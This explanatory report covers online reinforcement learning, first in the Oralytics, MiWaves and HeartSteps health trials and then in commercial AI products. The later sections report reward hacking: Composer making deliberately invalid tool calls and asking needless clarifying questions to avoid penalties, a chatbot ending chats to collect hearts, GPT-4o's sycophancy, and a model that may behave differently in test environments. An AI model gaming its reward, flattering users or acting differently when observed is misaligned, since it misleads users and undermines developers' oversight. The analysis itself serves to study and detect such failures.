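| Yellow | The algorithm cannot learn or choose actions properly | Data needed for the current state do not arrive | Fix it after any red faults |
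| Green | Analysts need to know about an event to interpret the data | Staff have repaired a crash but not recorded the details | Document it |

Red and yellow faults trigger an automatic email to the developers. A green issue stays open until someone records what happened, when, whom it affected and how staff fixed it. Because an issue may involve the controller or the app, Trella and colleagues advise the teams responsible for each component to agree before the trial on who will document what.

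The colours are a less reliable guide to how much a fault affected participants. The blank schedules left some people without prompts, but Trella and colleagues discuss the incident as a green issue because the RL service had worked correctly. They class the MiWaves mix-up as yellow, although someone received the wrong treatment. The loss of seven participants' data fits the definition of red. They wrote that, as of spring 2024, the RL algorithm had caused no red issues in Oralytics. That statement covers only faults the algorithm caused, so it does not show that participants and data were unharmed.

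### Fallback methods

A fallback method is a procedure, fixed in advance, that runs when the algorithm cannot choose an action or update properly. The two trials used these:

- **Saved schedule:** If an Oralytics phone could not get a new schedule, it followed the last one it had saved.
- **Random assignment:** If the Oralytics service could not build a schedule from its policy, it chose each action with probability 0.5. In MiWaves, the controller did the same if the algorithm failed to respond.
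- **Skipping bad data:** If data were missing or malformed, the software stored what it had but left it out of the update.
- **Keeping the last policy:** If an update failed in MiWaves, the algorithm continued with the most recent policy that had been completed.

With a fallback in place, many faults that would have been red become yellow, because participants still receive a reasonable treatment while developers look for the cause. But a fallback can't replace data that the database failed to save, and it doesn't help when somebody gets too many prompts in a week, because staff can only tell once the week is over.

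The saved schedules were the most useful fallback in Oralytics. Without them, the two outages would have left 23 and 24 people without new prompts for two days. Using them also lost little personalisation. Both outages fell between Wednesday and Friday, when no Sunday update was due, so a phone that had fetched its schedule the day before still used the current policy, only with slightly older information about the participant.

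Random assignment is cruder. If the policy had set someone's probability at 0.2, a full week of the fallback would raise the expected number of prompts from about three to seven. That hardly matters for a day or two of toothbrushing messages, but it would matter a great deal if the action were a dose of a drug. Trella and colleagues specify that the fallback probability should be reasonable for the person's situation.

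Skipping bad data can distort what the algorithm learns if the skipped data differ from the rest. In the time-zone cases, participants had missed their check-ins, so their scores would have been 0 or 1. Leaving them out removed some of the lowest scores from the updates, although there were too few to make much difference.

Keeping the last policy protects people from a half-finished update, but not from one that finishes using wrong but plausible numbers, because the software would mark that update as successful.

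### Nine checks or seventy-one

The Oralytics team had little time to build its monitoring system and chose broad checks. Its published list has three red checks and six yellow ones, most of which test whether data arrived in a usable form. The MiWaves team, which had more time and had learned from Oralytics, listed five red checks and 66 yellow error codes. Oralytics had a single alert for failed communication with the controller, while MiWaves had separate codes for a missing, malformed or invalid authorisation token (a digital pass that identifies the sender).

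According to Trella and colleagues, the broad checks were quicker to build, but developers spent longer finding the cause of each alert. The detailed checks took more work in advance and led to faster repairs. These findings come from the teams' own experience, and the trials differed in other ways. For example, MiWaves developers controlled their whole data pipeline, which would make faults easier to trace whichever checks they used.

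Even a long list of checks covers only the faults that somebody has thought of. The MiWaves team added its memory warning after two incidents, and its check on active participants after the mix-up. People reading summaries can notice problems that no check covers, as happened with the blank schedules. Oralytics staff looked at their dashboard every day, and the MiWaves team received a daily email showing how many messages each participant had been assigned over the last 14 decision points.

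The teams also defined an unreasonable number of prompts differently. The Oralytics list, which staff checked by hand, flags participants whom the algorithm assigned a prompt at all 14 decision points in a week, or at none. MiWaves used a stricter limit and automatically flagged anyone with messages at more than 80% of the week's decision points, or with no message at more than 80%.

Suppose an algorithm is working correctly and has settled on a 0.8 probability of sending a person each message. By chance, that person would exceed the Oralytics limit in about 4% of weeks and the MiWaves limit in about 45%. A stricter limit catches more real faults but also produces more false alarms. Even if MiWaves had sent every message with probability 0.5, the check should have gone off about six times among 122 people over four weeks. Yet Trella and colleagues report that neither trial detected an issue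 of this kind. Perhaps the software used a looser rule than the published one, or staff did not count chance alarms as issues.

### Which failures are special to online learning?

Most of these incidents could have happened in the same app with a fixed model, which would also need current data, enough memory and a correct list of participants. But in a system that keeps updating its policy, faulty data that reach an update can also alter the policy and affect later decisions.

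| Incident | Could it affect a fixed model? | Additional risk with online learning |
|---|---|---|
| Too many data requests | Yes | The algorithm has less to learn from |
| Blank schedules | Yes | Prompts that never arrived may count as sent |
| Memory shortage | Yes | A crash can interrupt an update |
| Wrong participant list | Yes, if it treats people individually | The algorithm may learn from results credited to the wrong person |
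| Wrong time of day | Yes | Later updates may use the wrong labels |

Suppose a prompt adds ten seconds of brushing, but because of the blank schedules, one in five of the prompts recorded as sent never reached the phone. If nobody corrects the records, the algorithm will estimate the benefit at eight seconds and may send fewer prompts from then on. With a fixed model, the same fault would deprive people of prompts only until developers repaired the controller.

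Fixing an error in an online algorithm can require correcting the data as well as the code. Both trials' algorithms used all earlier data at each update, so a wrong record would affect every later policy until somebody corrected or removed it. Using all the data also means that once the record is corrected, the next update produces the estimates that the corrected data support. But that update cannot undo the prompts people received in the meantime or recover the data a better policy would have produced.

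Staff must act faster when the policy changes more often. In Oralytics, developers who learned of a fault on Monday had until Sunday to keep it out of an update. MiWaves updated every night, so at least one update would run before a two-business-day repair was finished, and as many as four would run if the fault appeared on a Friday.

Nobody reviewed the new policies before they took effect. The software could check whether an update had finished and whether the probabilities lay between 0.2 and 0.8, but not whether the new policy made sense. Ghosh and colleagues warn that without dedicated monitoring, failures in such systems can spread "rapidly and silently" because the algorithm's decisions shape the data it learns from next.

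The teams in the two trials describe interrupted updates, missing data and misdirected treatment, but no case in which a bad record demonstrably distorted the policy for other people. The precautions may have worked, but some plausible-looking errors may also have gone unnoticed, since the checks mainly caught missing or unreadable data.

### What the monitoring guidelines leave out

In their 2026 guidelines, Trella and colleagues restrict the yellow category to technological failures, such as malformed data. They exclude what they call logical factors, such as bad initialisation, distribution shift and statistical efficiency.

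Each of these could make an algorithm serve people badly even if the software ran without errors. Bad initialisation means starting from wrong assumptions. For instance, the Oralytics prior assumed, partly based on a small pilot, that prompts would greatly benefit people who had opened the app the day before. If that estimate was far too high, the first recruits would have received too many prompts. After a distribution shift, the policy might suit people who joined in autumn but not those who joined in spring. An algorithm that uses its data inefficiently might still be learning when a participant's 140 decision points run out.

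In all three cases, the data would arrive in the right format, the database would respond, and every update would finish, so none of the six yellow checks in Oralytics would go off. A red check might go off if the policy sent someone an extreme number of prompts, but it only counts prompts, so it could not show whether they helped or annoyed that person.

There are practical reasons for leaving these problems out. Software can instantly recognise a malformed record and skip it, but a gradual loss of effect is much harder to detect. In the earlier example, the team would have needed more evenings of data than the whole trial produced to detect that people were tiring of evening prompts. Even if staff detected a problem, the registered protocol would discourage them from redesigning the algorithm halfway through.

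The guidelines therefore address the operational part of the gap that Trella and colleagues identified in 2024 but leave much of the statistical part open. According to the guidelines, their list is not exhaustive, and more advanced algorithms will probably need additional checks and fallback methods.

Neither trial had a control group for checking, while it ran, whether the learned policy was doing harm. The algorithm controlled every participant's prompts. Oralytics could have given half its participants prompts with a fixed probability of 0.5 and compared the two groups. But people's brushing habits vary so much that, according to the team's simulations, the difference between two groups of about 40 would have had a standard error of between 11 and 12 seconds. If each prompt added ten seconds of brushing and the algorithm learned to send prompts on 80% of occasions instead of 50%, average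 brushing time would rise by only three seconds. The comparison could not have detected a gain or loss of that size.

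## Why does a learning algorithm's data need different records and statistics?

After a trial, researchers want to know whether the prompts worked, for whom, and whether another policy would have done better. An online algorithm changes its policy as it learns, so its data are adaptively collected, meaning that earlier data affect how later data are collected. The usual formulas for averages and margins of error can give wrong results on such data, and the corrected formulas use numbers that an ordinary trial database would not contain.

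### Why a plain average comes out too low

Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and an algorithm tries it again only if the first try succeeds.

| What happens | Chance | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The first try fails, so there is no second | 1/2 | 0 |
| The first succeeds and the second fails | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Both succeed | 1/4 | 1 |

The expected recorded rate is ½ × 0 + ¼ × 0.5 + ¼ × 1 = 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5. It is too low because a first success leads to another try, which tends to bring the average down towards the true rate, while a first failure ends the trials and leaves the average at zero.

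In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017), Nie, Tian and colleagues proved that an option's recorded average is, on average, too low whenever good results make an algorithm more likely to choose that option again. With more than two options, their proof also requires that when the algorithm passes over an option, that option's results do not affect which of the others it chooses. Greedy rules and Thompson sampling meet these conditions. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) illustrates the effect with three options whose true averages were 1, 2 and 3. Over 10,000 simulated runs of Thompson sampling, the recorded average was too low for all three.

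The errors may not cancel when researchers compare two actions. The 0.375 example is a special case of a formula that Nie and colleagues give for two actions. In the example, the second action always succeeds, so its average is correct and the gap between the two appears to be 0.625 instead of 0.5. With other success rates, the apparent gap can be smaller than the true one.

Pooling data from many people can remove this bias. If 1,000 people each went through the example, researchers would expect about 750 successes in 1,500 tries, or half. The bias is therefore a greater concern when researchers average each person's results separately, as in HeartSteps. But pooling works here only because the success rate never changes. If the rate varies with the time of day or the week of the trial, the pooled total gives too much weight to the times when the algorithm chose the action most often.

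### Weighting by the probability of the action

Suppose people brush for 60 seconds in the morning and 80 in the evening, and a prompt adds ten seconds at either time. The policy sends prompts with probability 0.2 in the morning and 0.8 in the evening. In 100 mornings and 100 evenings, the typical results would be:

| Occasion | Number | Seconds of brushing | Weight | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
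| Morning, prompt | 20 | 70 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 100 |
| Morning, no prompt | 80 | 60 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 100 |
| Evening, prompt | 80 | 90 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 100 |
| Evening, no prompt | 20 | 80 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 100 |

The plain average brushing time was 86 seconds with a prompt and 64 without. Most of this 22-second difference arises because the algorithm sent more prompts in the evening, when people brush longer anyway, so it overstates the benefit of prompts.

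Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by dividing each result by the probability of the action that the person received. An occasion that had only a one-in-five chance of occurring counts five times, so it also stands in for the four similar occasions on which the algorithm chose the other action. If *Y* is the brushing time and *p* the probability of a prompt, the estimated average with prompts is

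(1 / *n*) × the sum of *Y* / *p* over all occasions with a prompt

where *n* is the number of all occasions, here 200. For occasions without a prompt, 1 − *p* replaces *p*. The weighted averages are 80 and 70 seconds, and the difference is the true ten.

The calculation requires the probability that the system actually used. If the software recorded 0.5 for an evening prompt when the true probability was 0.8, the weight would be 2 instead of 1.25, making that term 1.6 times its correct size. Repeating this mistake every evening would raise the estimated benefit from ten seconds to 61. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *n* would reduce the estimate to about 17 seconds, which is still too high.

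An analyst of the Oralytics data could easily make such a mistake by using a probability of 0.5 for every fault. That value would be wrong for the two outages, when phones followed saved schedules that used the policy's own probabilities.

To estimate how a different policy would have performed over time, researchers multiply the weights of successive decisions, so errors in those weights also multiply. If the same mistake occurred at seven prompts in a row, a participant's weight would be about 27 times too large.

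A related method subtracts the probability of a prompt from the action. If the probability is 0.8, a prompt counts as +0.2 and no prompt as −0.8. These values average to zero over repeated draws, so errors in predicting how long someone would have brushed without a prompt tend to cancel out. The Oralytics algorithm used this method in its reward model, so it needed past probabilities for its Sunday updates as well as for the later analysis.

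### Why probabilities stay away from 0 and 1

If an algorithm never sends prompts in some state, weighting the data cannot show what a prompt would have done there. If it sends prompts 1% of the time in that state, each prompt sent has a weight of 100, and a few unusual evenings can dominate the result.

Yao, Brunskill and colleagues (2020), in *Power Constrained Bandits*, worked out how far probabilities can go before a trial loses statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect. What a decision reveals about the effect is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, 0.16 when *p* is 0.2 or 0.8, and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01. The trial has enough power if, at every decision point,

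*p*(1 − *p*) ≥ *c*σ² / *D*

where σ² is the variance of the noise, *D* is the sum of the squared effects over all participants and decision points, and *c* depends on the power that researchers want. Any algorithm that stays within the resulting limits meets the target, even one designed to reduce the power as much as possible.

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, *c* is about 7.85. With 62 seconds of noise and the 11,060 decision points in Oralytics, limits of 0.2 and 0.8 would be enough to detect an average benefit of about four seconds, and limits of 0.03 and 0.97 would be enough to detect one of ten seconds. Narrower limits are still useful because researchers also want to study particular groups and situations, for which they have much less data.

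These limits reduce the benefit to participants somewhat. In Oralytics, someone helped by every prompt would still miss about 28 of 140. Yao and colleagues estimated the loss in a simulation based on HeartSteps, with 20 people over 90 days. The learning algorithms reached the 80% power target only with limits, which for one algorithm reduced activity by about 100 steps per person per day. Sending suggestions at random half the time gave the most power but the least activity.

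The guarantee depends on a correct model of how the effect varies. In a simulation where the model left out one relevant feature, one algorithm's statistical power fell to about 40%, despite the limits.

Some ways of imposing limits also require two sets of records. In one method from Yao and colleagues, software randomly reverses some of the algorithm's choices. The algorithm's data contain its original choice, while the researchers' data contain the action the person received. If a team kept only the algorithm's data, its analysis would include prompts that some people never received.

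### Participants who share a policy are not independent

Yao and colleagues assumed a separate algorithm for each person. When one algorithm pools everyone's data, each person's results help decide what the others receive. Suppose early results happen to make prompts look more effective than they are. The next policy then sends everyone more prompts, and if this tires people, everyone's brushing gets worse together.

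Ordinary standard errors assume that such chance differences are separate for each person and so tend to cancel out. If the outcomes of any two participants have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average across *n* people is

(σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where σ² is now the variance between people. With 79 participants, a correlation of only 0.01 would increase the variance by 78% and the standard error by about a third.

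Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022), in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data*, derived a correction. The usual formula, called the sandwich estimator, calculates how far each person's data pull the final estimate up or down, then squares and averages these pulls. The corrected version also counts each person's indirect influence through the policy:

total pull = direct pull + the sum, over all updates, of (the person's pull on the update × the update's effect on the final estimate)

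Both formulas were tested on simulated trials with 50 decision points per person. People's outcomes depended on how many treatments they had recently received, but neither the learning algorithm nor the later analysis accounted for this. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of trials. The table shows how often it did so with 100 participants.

| Effect of recent treatments | How sharply the policy reacted to data | Usual formula | Corrected formula |
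|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Gently | 93.5% | 97.0% |
| Weak | Sharply | 77.6% | 96.5% |
| Strong | Gently | 87.6% | 95.9% |
| Strong | Sharply | 52.9% | 94.4% |

Adding participants did not make the usual formula's confidence intervals more reliable. In the hardest case, they contained the true value in only 46% of trials with 500 people, compared with 95% for the corrected formula. The corrected formula was less reliable in small trials, where its intervals contained the true value 91% of the time with 50 people.

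The two formulas agree in large samples if the analysts' model of people's outcomes is correct, but the three researchers think correct models are rare in digital health. The main analysis in Oralytics estimates the effect of sending a prompt at one decision point, given that earlier prompts followed the policies in use at the time. A policy that had sent more prompts beforehand might have left people more tired, in which case the same analysis would have found a smaller effect.

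Medical statisticians have long studied adaptive data from trials that shift patients towards promising treatments. But most of that work concerns trials that make one decision per patient, whereas Oralytics made 140.

The correction does not yet cover every online trial, because it requires probabilities that stay away from zero and change smoothly with the data. Gazi and colleagues say more work is also needed on algorithms, such as the one in MiWaves, that use mixed effects to combine pooling with personalisation.

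### Would a second trial give the same answer?

A result is replicable if a new trial with different people from the same population produces a similar one. Results normally vary less between larger trials, but Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this does not happen. In it, each person has two decision points. Treatment has no effect at the first and lowers the reward by 0.25 at the second.

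Suppose the algorithm treats people at random at the first decision point. At the second, it has a 0.9 probability of choosing whichever action looks better so far. Since the first treatment had no effect, chance decides which action that is. In half of all trials, the algorithm treats 90% of people at the second decision point and the average reward over both points is −0.1125, while in the other half it treats 10% and the average is −0.0125. Two teams could each enrol 100,000 people, measure their own trial's average reward very precisely and still get different results.

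Thompson sampling also has this problem, because its probability of sending a prompt depends on the estimated benefit divided by the uncertainty of that estimate. If the true benefit is zero, both the estimate and its uncertainty get closer to zero with more data, but their ratio keeps varying from trial to trial. The probability of sending a prompt is then about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however large the trial.

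Smooth action selection, which Oralytics used, avoids these jumps. With the sharp rule, an estimated benefit of +0.01 gives a probability of 0.9 and an estimate of −0.01 gives 0.1. An S-shaped curve such as

0.1 + 0.8 / (1 + e^(−5*x*))

gives 0.51 and 0.49 instead, where *x* is the estimated benefit. As a trial grows, estimates from different runs come closer together, and so do the policies. For this to work, the curve must not become steeper as data accumulate.

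Smoothness can reduce the reward. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 people, a smooth algorithm earned an average of 0.213, while one with a sharp rule earned 0.46. But about 95% of the smooth algorithm's confidence intervals contained the true average reward, compared with 23% of the sharp algorithm's intervals when the researchers used the standard formula.

In a simulation based on the Oralytics pilot, average brushing was 94.0 seconds with the smooth algorithm and 94.1 with the sharp one, and intervals for both were accurate about 95% of the time. Smoothness may therefore have made little difference in the real trial. But the team could not know this in advance, and the precaution would have reduced brushing time very little.

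### What a team has to save

A team using a fixed policy can save the model once and recalculate any probability later if it also has the original inputs, but a team using an online algorithm has to know which policy the system used for each decision. The records that Trella and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues recommend therefore include much more than the algorithm version that researchers report under CONSORT-AI.

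| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| The inputs as the algorithm received them, with the time on the person's device | Later corrections can hide what the algorithm had to work with |
| Values filled in for missing data, separately from the real ones | A rerun with the real values may produce a different decision |
| The action and its probability | Analysts need both for weighting |
| The seed for each random process | The same seed reproduces the same random draws |
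| Every policy, with the data used to update it | Others can check each step of the learning |
| Each version of the code and its software packages, with the time and reason for any change | Rerunning old decisions with new code may give different results |

Trella and colleagues also saved the raw sensor data used to calculate the reward, because the reward includes a penalty for over-prompting and the main outcome of Oralytics is brushing quality without that penalty.

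If there is too much sensor data to keep, Ghosh and colleagues recommend saving the summaries the algorithm used and the code that produced them. They also advise teams to check before a trial that they can recreate the algorithm's updates from the saved data. In Oralytics and MiWaves, researchers recalculated the model after each update and compared the result with the trial's own records.

Such checks establish reproducibility, which means that the same data and code give the same result, but not replicability.

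### HeartSteps: better data replaced the data the algorithm used

In one HeartSteps trial, recent step counts sometimes arrived too late for the algorithm to use. The software filled the gaps with estimates and based its decisions on those. When the real counts arrived, they overwrote the estimates, which the software had not saved.

The resulting data described people's walking more accurately but no longer showed the values the algorithm had used. Suppose the software estimated that someone had walked 500 steps and sent a suggestion with probability 0.6, but the person had walked 3,000. Rerunning the algorithm with the correct count might give a probability of 0.3. An analyst could mistake the difference for a software fault, or use 0.3 instead of 0.6 when weighting the data, which would double that suggestion's weight.

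Ghosh and colleagues report that nobody could reconstruct how the algorithm had made some of its decisions, which limited a later analysis of the trial. Saving the probability at the time of each decision would have kept the weighting correct, but reproducing the decision also requires the estimated step count that the algorithm used. The team should have kept both that estimate, to explain the decision, and the real step count, to study the person's activity.

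### MiWaves: a bug fix with a new version number

When the MiWaves developers fixed the time-of-day bug partway through the pilot, they recorded the change and the new version number, so researchers can tell which code version made each decision.

A bug like this does not necessarily ruin the data. If the software treated an evening as a morning and sent a message with probability 0.3, the true probability was still 0.3, so weighting remains valid. The analyst needs the correct time of day to study how people responded, but also needs the incorrect time to reproduce the software's decision. Without the version number, an analyst who reran the decision with the corrected code could get a different probability and not know why.

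With nightly updates, a single version of the code produced many policies, so the version number alone would not identify the policy. Each decision therefore needs one label for the code and one for the policy.

Careful record-keeping cannot solve every problem with commercial equipment. The Oralytics toothbrush had no internal storage, so some brushing data was permanently lost when the connection failed. A fitness tracker's maker can also change the device's step-counting method without telling researchers. The same walk would then produce a different count, and researchers would find no explanation in the trial's own code.

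## What happens when commercial AI products learn from their users within hours?

The health trials revised small statistical models once a day or once a week. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has retrained a large language model on its users' responses as often as every five hours. The model, Composer, powers a coding agent that reads and edits files and runs commands to carry out a programmer's written request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method. Cursor has since become Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

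### A new version every five hours

Cursor first trains Composer in simulated coding environments. Software can imitate a programmer's computer closely, but it is much harder to imitate the person who gives the agent instructions and judges its work. The company therefore adds a stage of training with real users, which it calls real-time RL:

1. Cursor serves the current version to users and collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) from their sessions.
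2. Software turns users' responses into rewards.
3. The training program calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and produces a new version.
4. Cursor runs the new version through several sets of tests to check that it has not become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes a set of tests called CursorBench. Its tasks come from the company's own engineers. The requests are short, typically about 390 characters, but a typical solution changes 181 lines of code. Other tests check how the model handles ambiguous requests and interruptions, and whether it leaves the code alone when a user only asks a question.

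Such tests can miss a slow decline. A five-hour cycle allows about 34 releases a week. If each version scored 0.1 percentage points lower than the last, no single comparison would look alarming, but the score would fall by 3.4 points in a week. Comparing every version with the same older one would reveal the decline. Jackson and colleagues do not say which comparison Cursor makes, or whether a person approves each release.

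The training method is the main reason these products update their models so quickly. The model varies its actions at random, and a policy gradient method then makes actions that earned high rewards more likely and those that earned low rewards less likely. In its basic form, the method works only with actions chosen by the current version of the model, so developers need to collect new data after every update.

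Cursor had already used this method for Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

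0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and releasing a version and collecting data for the next step took between one and a half and two hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same number of requests, that means only about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted ones.

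Composer is a borderline case of online RL. Strictly, it is a series of fixed models, because each version has to pass tests before release. But each version learns from data that the previous one helped to produce, and the next version replaces it before anyone can study its effects for long.

### What the A/B tests found

In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Cursor tested its improvements to Composer 1.5 this way.

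| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but Jackson and colleagues do not report starting values, numbers of users or margins of error. If the percentages are relative and 80% of edits stayed in the code before, about 82% would stay now. The company has enough users to measure a difference of that size precisely, but readers cannot check how precise its measurements were.

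### How Composer avoided low rewards

Reward hacking means earning a high measured reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, if the reward includes a measure of code complexity, a model might split its code into needlessly small functions. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that arose while Composer was learning from users.

In one case, the model learned to make invalid tool calls on purpose. A tool call is a request in a set format that Composer must write to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the tool call was invalid. Suppose Composer succeeds at a hard task 20% of the time, and success earns +1 and failure −1. A real attempt then has an expected reward of −0.6, while an invalid call earns neither reward nor penalty. Each penalty makes real attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible responses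 must add up to one, other responses, including invalid calls, become more likely.

Composer began producing broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with broken calls and treating them as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not say how the company discovered the problem.

Oralytics and MiWaves also left malformed data out of their updates, but their algorithms could only decide whether to send a message, so they could not avoid a low reward by producing malformed data. A language model trained with the same precaution can do this, because it writes some of the text that the data filter examines.

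The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 otherwise, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking a question has the higher expected reward. Asking is the right choice if the request is unclear, but the reward also favors asking when the request is clear and the edit is merely difficult.

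Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became a worse choice than editing, and the share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate. A similar reward made sense for Tab because programmers can keep typing when it shows nothing, whereas someone who asks Composer for an edit and gets a question is still waiting for the edit.

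A test for over-eager editing would not have caught this, since a model that edits less would do better on it. The share of edits that stay in the code can also be misleading. Suppose users make 60 easy requests and 40 risky ones, and keep 90% of the easy edits and 50% of the risky ones. They keep 74 edits out of 100. If the agent asks a question instead of attempting half of the risky edits, they keep 64 out of 80. The rate rises from 74% to 80%, but users get ten fewer useful edits. Cursor's published A/B results do not include the number of edits, although the fall in dissatisfied follow-ups suggests the gain was real.

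### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real use but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object. They write that "if our reward truly captures what users want", a higher reward must mean a better model, and each attempted hack serves as a bug report.

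That conclusion follows if its condition is met, but the reward did not meet it in either of Cursor's cases. Users probably saw the failures that followed broken tool calls, but the training software discarded the evidence. Staff had to look at how often Composer edited code to find the problem with clarifying questions, because the reward alone would not have revealed it.

Staff can watch for odd behaviour in simulations too. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments during simulated training, and sometimes used only the terminal instead of its other tools. The team noticed and added rewards to discourage such habits.

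Users can also object only to problems they notice in time. Composer typically received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a programmer discovered a security flaw six months later, that would be far too late for a five-hour cycle, and they might have been happy with the code until then.

Real use has an advantage over simulation because it shows how a model normally behaves. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor explained that a model can sometimes work out that it is running in a fake environment. If it behaves differently there, the tests before each release also become less reliable, because they take place in artificial environments.

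Users sometimes reward the hack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to attract more "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, so the researchers trained a second model to predict which responses would, and used its predictions as a reward. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and gave the predicted Love reactions a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

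In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the two versions trained for hearts received 9.7% and 28% more hearts than the version with no such reward, but their scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The version with the stronger incentive also began to end conversations unnecessarily, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often send a heart as they finish a chat, so the version could get more hearts by saying goodbye. The rising number of hearts looked like success, and the researchers found the problem when they read the responses.

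### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had trained and tested the new version before releasing it, as it had with five major updates since May 2024, so this was not online RL. But users' feedback had helped to train the update, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it passed the company's checks.

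The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

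Before release, OpenAI's offline tests had generally good results, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific release test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

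The A/B tests could not independently check the new reward, because both depended heavily on whether people liked the answers. If both favour flattery, a flattering model will score well on each, and the tests will not reveal the problem. Cursor faces the same risk wherever its tests and reward rely on similar signs of satisfaction.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

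OpenAI could roll back the release because it knew which version to restore. A model updated every five hours could have gone through 19 versions in the four days between the start of the release and the start of the rollback. Staff would have had to find the last good one, and later versions would already have learned from users' reactions to the flattery.

### A slower cycle at Meta

Meta takes longer over each version of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions, eight of which were released after the public launch in July 2024. Meta trains each version partly on recent conversations, and releases only those that pass automated tests and a review by people who try to provoke bad behaviour. It also compares new models with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic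 in each group. Cursor could release about 34 versions in that time, so it could not test each one for a week before releasing the next.

Seven of the eight versions increased both the share of people using the characters and how much those people used them. The exception, version 12, left the number of users almost unchanged and reduced how much they used the product by 2.9%. The warning signs were in the scores from the reward model, which Meta had trained to predict which responses people would prefer. It rated version 12's responses above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing. The new version had learned to exploit quirks in the reward model's scoring that did not match people's actual preferences.

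Meta now treats a large gap between the two figures as a warning and tries to keep the preference rate below 65%. The week-long test measured the fall in use directly, but only because Meta wanted to increase use. It would not show whether people benefited from spending longer with an AI character.

### Recording errors in Microsoft's Decision Service

Commercial products were learning from users within minutes before today's language models existed. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that used contextual bandits to choose news stories for the MSN homepage. It deployed a new policy every five minutes and picked stories at random for a third of its decisions so that it could keep learning. In a two-week test, one section of the page received over 25% more clicks than it did with the editors'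 ordering.

Learning quickly can help a news system get more clicks. One day after its training data was collected, a policy got 73% as many clicks as a policy trained on the current day's data. After two days, it got 46% as many. But faster updates give staff less time to find errors in the records.

Agarwal and colleagues had encountered several such errors in practice. To measure their effects, they introduced each error into a day of MSN data, trained a policy on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. When the records were correct, the performance estimated during training was within 5% of the test result.

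| Error in the training data | Gap between estimate and test result |
|---|---|
| The data include a marker for the chosen story, which does not exist until after the choice | 8.7 times |
| Editors replace 10% of the chosen stories, and the log pairs their choice with the algorithm's probability | 3.0 times |
| Information about users is present in training but missing when the system makes decisions | 2.4 times |
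| Clicks on the two most popular stories reach the system before other clicks | 1.3 times |
| A fifth of users' browsing histories change between the decision and the training | 1.2 times |

The changed browsing histories resemble the step counts that HeartSteps overwrote. Early clicks are a particular problem for a system that learns from each response as it arrives, because people click quickly on sensational headlines and the system would temporarily favour them. The Decision Service waited ten minutes before using any result, so that slower responses could arrive. Cursor expects a similar difficulty as its agents take on longer tasks, because users may then return only every few hours.

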